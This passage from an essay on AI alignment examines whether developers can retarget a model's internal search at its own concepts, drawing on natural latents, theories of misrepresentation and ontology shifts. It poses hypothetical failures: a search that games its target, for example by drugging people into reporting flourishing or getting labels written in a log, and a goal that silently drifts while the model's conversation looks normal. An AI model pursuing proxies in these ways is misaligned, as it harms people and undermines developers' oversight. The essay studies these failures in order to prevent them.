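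A hypothetical delivery robot's map marks cafés with a pattern of activity spread over many squares, but its route planner accepts only a single pair of coordinates. The planner couldn't use the café pattern directly, even if the pattern identified every café correctly. Someone would first have to translate it, perhaps into the coordinates of the nearest café. Wentworth hopes to write the target in the model's own concepts, which assumes that the model's search can use them in that form.

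The coding experiment doesn't test this assumption, because Sen Sharma and colleagues took their substitute state from a run in which the task was already phrased as a request. A stricter test would take the state from text that only describes the task, such as a report that another company's program checks for palindromes. If transplanting that state made the model write a palindrome check, that would be evidence that a description can serve as a goal. If the model only mentioned palindromes, the edit would have activated a concept without making it a goal.

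The historical account doesn't help much with the edit. Training kept the concept because it helped the model predict, and may have kept the search because it helped the model solve problems, but it never selected for the two working together in this way. Theorists like Millikan tie a state's content to the part of the system that responds to it. On their view, the search is a new consumer that has never used this input successfully. The concept may keep its old content as a description, but its history doesn't establish what it means as a goal.

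### What natural abstractions would secure

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical condition under which two minds' concepts must correspond. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent. Alice's latent Λ is natural if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

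and

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. The first condition requires Λ to account for everything that connects the two parts. The second requires each part alone to reveal Λ. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions approximately. Measuring either of two distant regions gives the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region say almost nothing about the other.

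They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, as long as Bob's also accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. This works because X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's latent on their own, so they share that information, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share. The guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, since once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent can then be recovered from his only if X₁ alone reveals it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

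This is a substantial result because it gives an exact condition for translation between minds that may work very differently. But the theorem guarantees only that the model contains the information, which meets Harding's criterion of information but not necessarily the criterion of use. The model might encode the information in a complicated way, and its search might not use it. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and that people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

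Human flourishing probably does not qualify. Suppose half of people flourish, and a person's survey answers (X₁) and medical record (X₂) each identify whether they do with 90 per cent accuracy. Either source alone then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The theorem's approximate version limits the uncertainty that remains after translation to twice this amount plus any failure of the first condition. The limit is therefore at least 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing because the uncertainty was only one bit to begin with. At 99 per cent accuracy, the limit would fall to 0.16 bits.

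The guarantee also covers only the parts of the world the agents agree about. If X₁ and X₂ are daylight photographs of the same animal, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" are the same variable, so the theorem can't distinguish them. A model that predicts much better than people will disagree with them in some cases, and those are the cases where developers most need a reliable translation.

Experiments on real networks don't settle how common such shared concepts are. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) notes that researchers often find some convergence between models trained for similar tasks, but that its extent is unclear. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that models' representations share a structure from the claim that this structure represents the world accurately. Models trained on the same human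 writing could agree because they learned the same mistakes.

### Selection history or bad predictions

Wentworth discussed errors of this kind with the philosopher Steve Petersen in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Petersen illustrated the disjunction problem with a neuron that responds to pictures of both the actress Halle Berry and an impersonator. Wentworth pointed out that researchers face the same problem because their interpretability methods are "mostly correlative". A state that really does represent horses may seem to have several meanings just because the network is sometimes wrong about horses.

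This could lead developers to retarget a search at the wrong concept. In the farm example, the horse state was right 97 per cent of the time. Suppose another state tracks what the farm's staff will write in their log, and matches their labels perfectly. A developer who picks the state with the highest accuracy will choose this other state, and the search will look for ways to get "horse" written in the log.

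The remedy proposed in the dialogue is selection history, following Millikan. Wentworth presents this as one way to make sense of error, but says he doesn't necessarily think it is the right one. A commenter questioned whether it works even for the cow at night. If nobody's ancestors ever met a cow at night, selection never acted against responding to one. The commenter suggested looking at future selection instead. On this view, the earlier response was an error if a friend points out the cow's horns and the mistake stops happening.

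Another commenter proposed that being wrong means making bad predictions. If the horse state leads someone to expect a horse when they switch on a torch, and the light reveals a cow, they were wrong. If they expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the state may have meant "horse or cow at night". A later comment went further, suggesting that all beliefs are about future observations. A reply, apparently by Wentworth, said this was much closer to his own view and that he and Petersen sometimes argue about it.

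The prediction view has two advantages. It is a functional-role account with an outside check, because the state's effects include predictions that researchers can compare with what happens. Researchers can also apply it without a training record. They could show a network the dark picture, record its prediction of the next picture, and then turn on the light to check the prediction.

But this view can't identify every error that matters here. Suppose a thief replaces the vault's diamond so skilfully that no later observation will ever reveal the swap. The belief that the diamond is still there leads to no bad prediction, yet most people would call it false. Predictions also have to be about something, so the view must explain what makes a state a prediction of brown fur. This is easy for a language model's final output, because the next word shows whether the prediction was right. However,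 a model can correctly predict that a document will say something false. Petersen similarly says that a language model that repeats a falsehood may still be doing well by its own standards.

The greatest limitation for retargeting is that a goal doesn't predict anything. A model can predict exactly what a plan will do and still have a target that differs from what its developers meant, in which case good predictions would help it reach the wrong outcome.

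### Plans that fit the representation but miss its object

As an example of the first failure, suppose developers choose a concept of flourishing that fits nearly every case people have described. The search then finds a plan to give everyone a drug that makes them report being healthy, busy and content. The model correctly predicts this outcome, and it fits the concept, but few people would call it flourishing.

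Such plans become more likely as the real aim becomes harder to achieve. Suppose the search considers plans at random and accepts the first one that fits the concept.

| Plans that achieve the real aim | Plans that only fit the concept | Chance that the accepted plan only fits the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

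The concept's error rate is the same in each row. A developer who tests retargeting on easy aims, as in the first row, could therefore get good results and be badly misled about hard ones. A search for the best-fitting plan can do even worse if the misleading plans fit the concept more closely than the good ones.

The three accounts describe this failure differently. On a correlational account, the search has left the reference distribution. On a functional-role account, the concept correctly fills its new role of guiding the search towards outcomes that fit it, and the result is a failure only relative to what the developers intended. On a historical account, the result can count as an error if training selected the concept for tracking flourishing, but not if training selected it for predicting what people would write. On all three accounts, retargeting may have solved the inner alignment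 problem, because the search optimizes for exactly the concept it was given.

### When the model revises its concepts

The other failure, which Byrnes also feared for his agent, can occur even if the target was right at first. Wentworth warns that it may "fall apart" unless the model handles ontology shifts well. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world, and it shifts when the system replaces or reorganises them. For example, people treated jade as one kind of stone until nineteenth-century chemists showed that the word covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

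If developers set a model's search to collect jade and the model then makes this discovery, what happens next depends on how the search stores its target.

| How the search stores "jade" | Likely result after the discovery |
|---|---|
| A copy of the old activation pattern | Thoughts about either mineral no longer match it well, so the search loses its target or prefers whatever still produces the pattern |
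| A link to the units that represented jade | The target becomes whatever those units now represent, perhaps only jadeite |
| A frozen copy of the old world model, which judges each plan | The target stays the same, but the copy can't judge plans that depend on the new discovery |

With jade, people could notice the problem and say which minerals they want. A change in a concept such as "what the user intends" could be much harder to notice, because the model might keep using the words normally in conversation while its search followed a different representation.

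Natural latents offer partial protection. Wentworth and Lorell show that if an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory accounts for everything that connects them, then the new theory's latents determine any natural latent of the old one. Under those conditions, a target that is a natural latent always has a translation into the model's new concepts. But the developers, or the model itself, would still have to find that translation and update the search's target. If the old concept was not natural, there might be several reasonable translations and no fact about the old concept that determines which is correct.

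Wentworth suggests retargeting regularly during training, which would help developers keep up with changes in the concept. Each time, though, they would have to identify the concept again, using examples that people can still judge. If the model keeps learning after deployment, developers also need to detect a revision before the search acts on it. They could have the search rank a fixed set of test outcomes after each round of learning, and pause the model if the ranking changes. That would catch a switch from jade to jadeite if the tests included both jadeite and nephrite, but someone who had never heard of nephrite would have no reason to include it.
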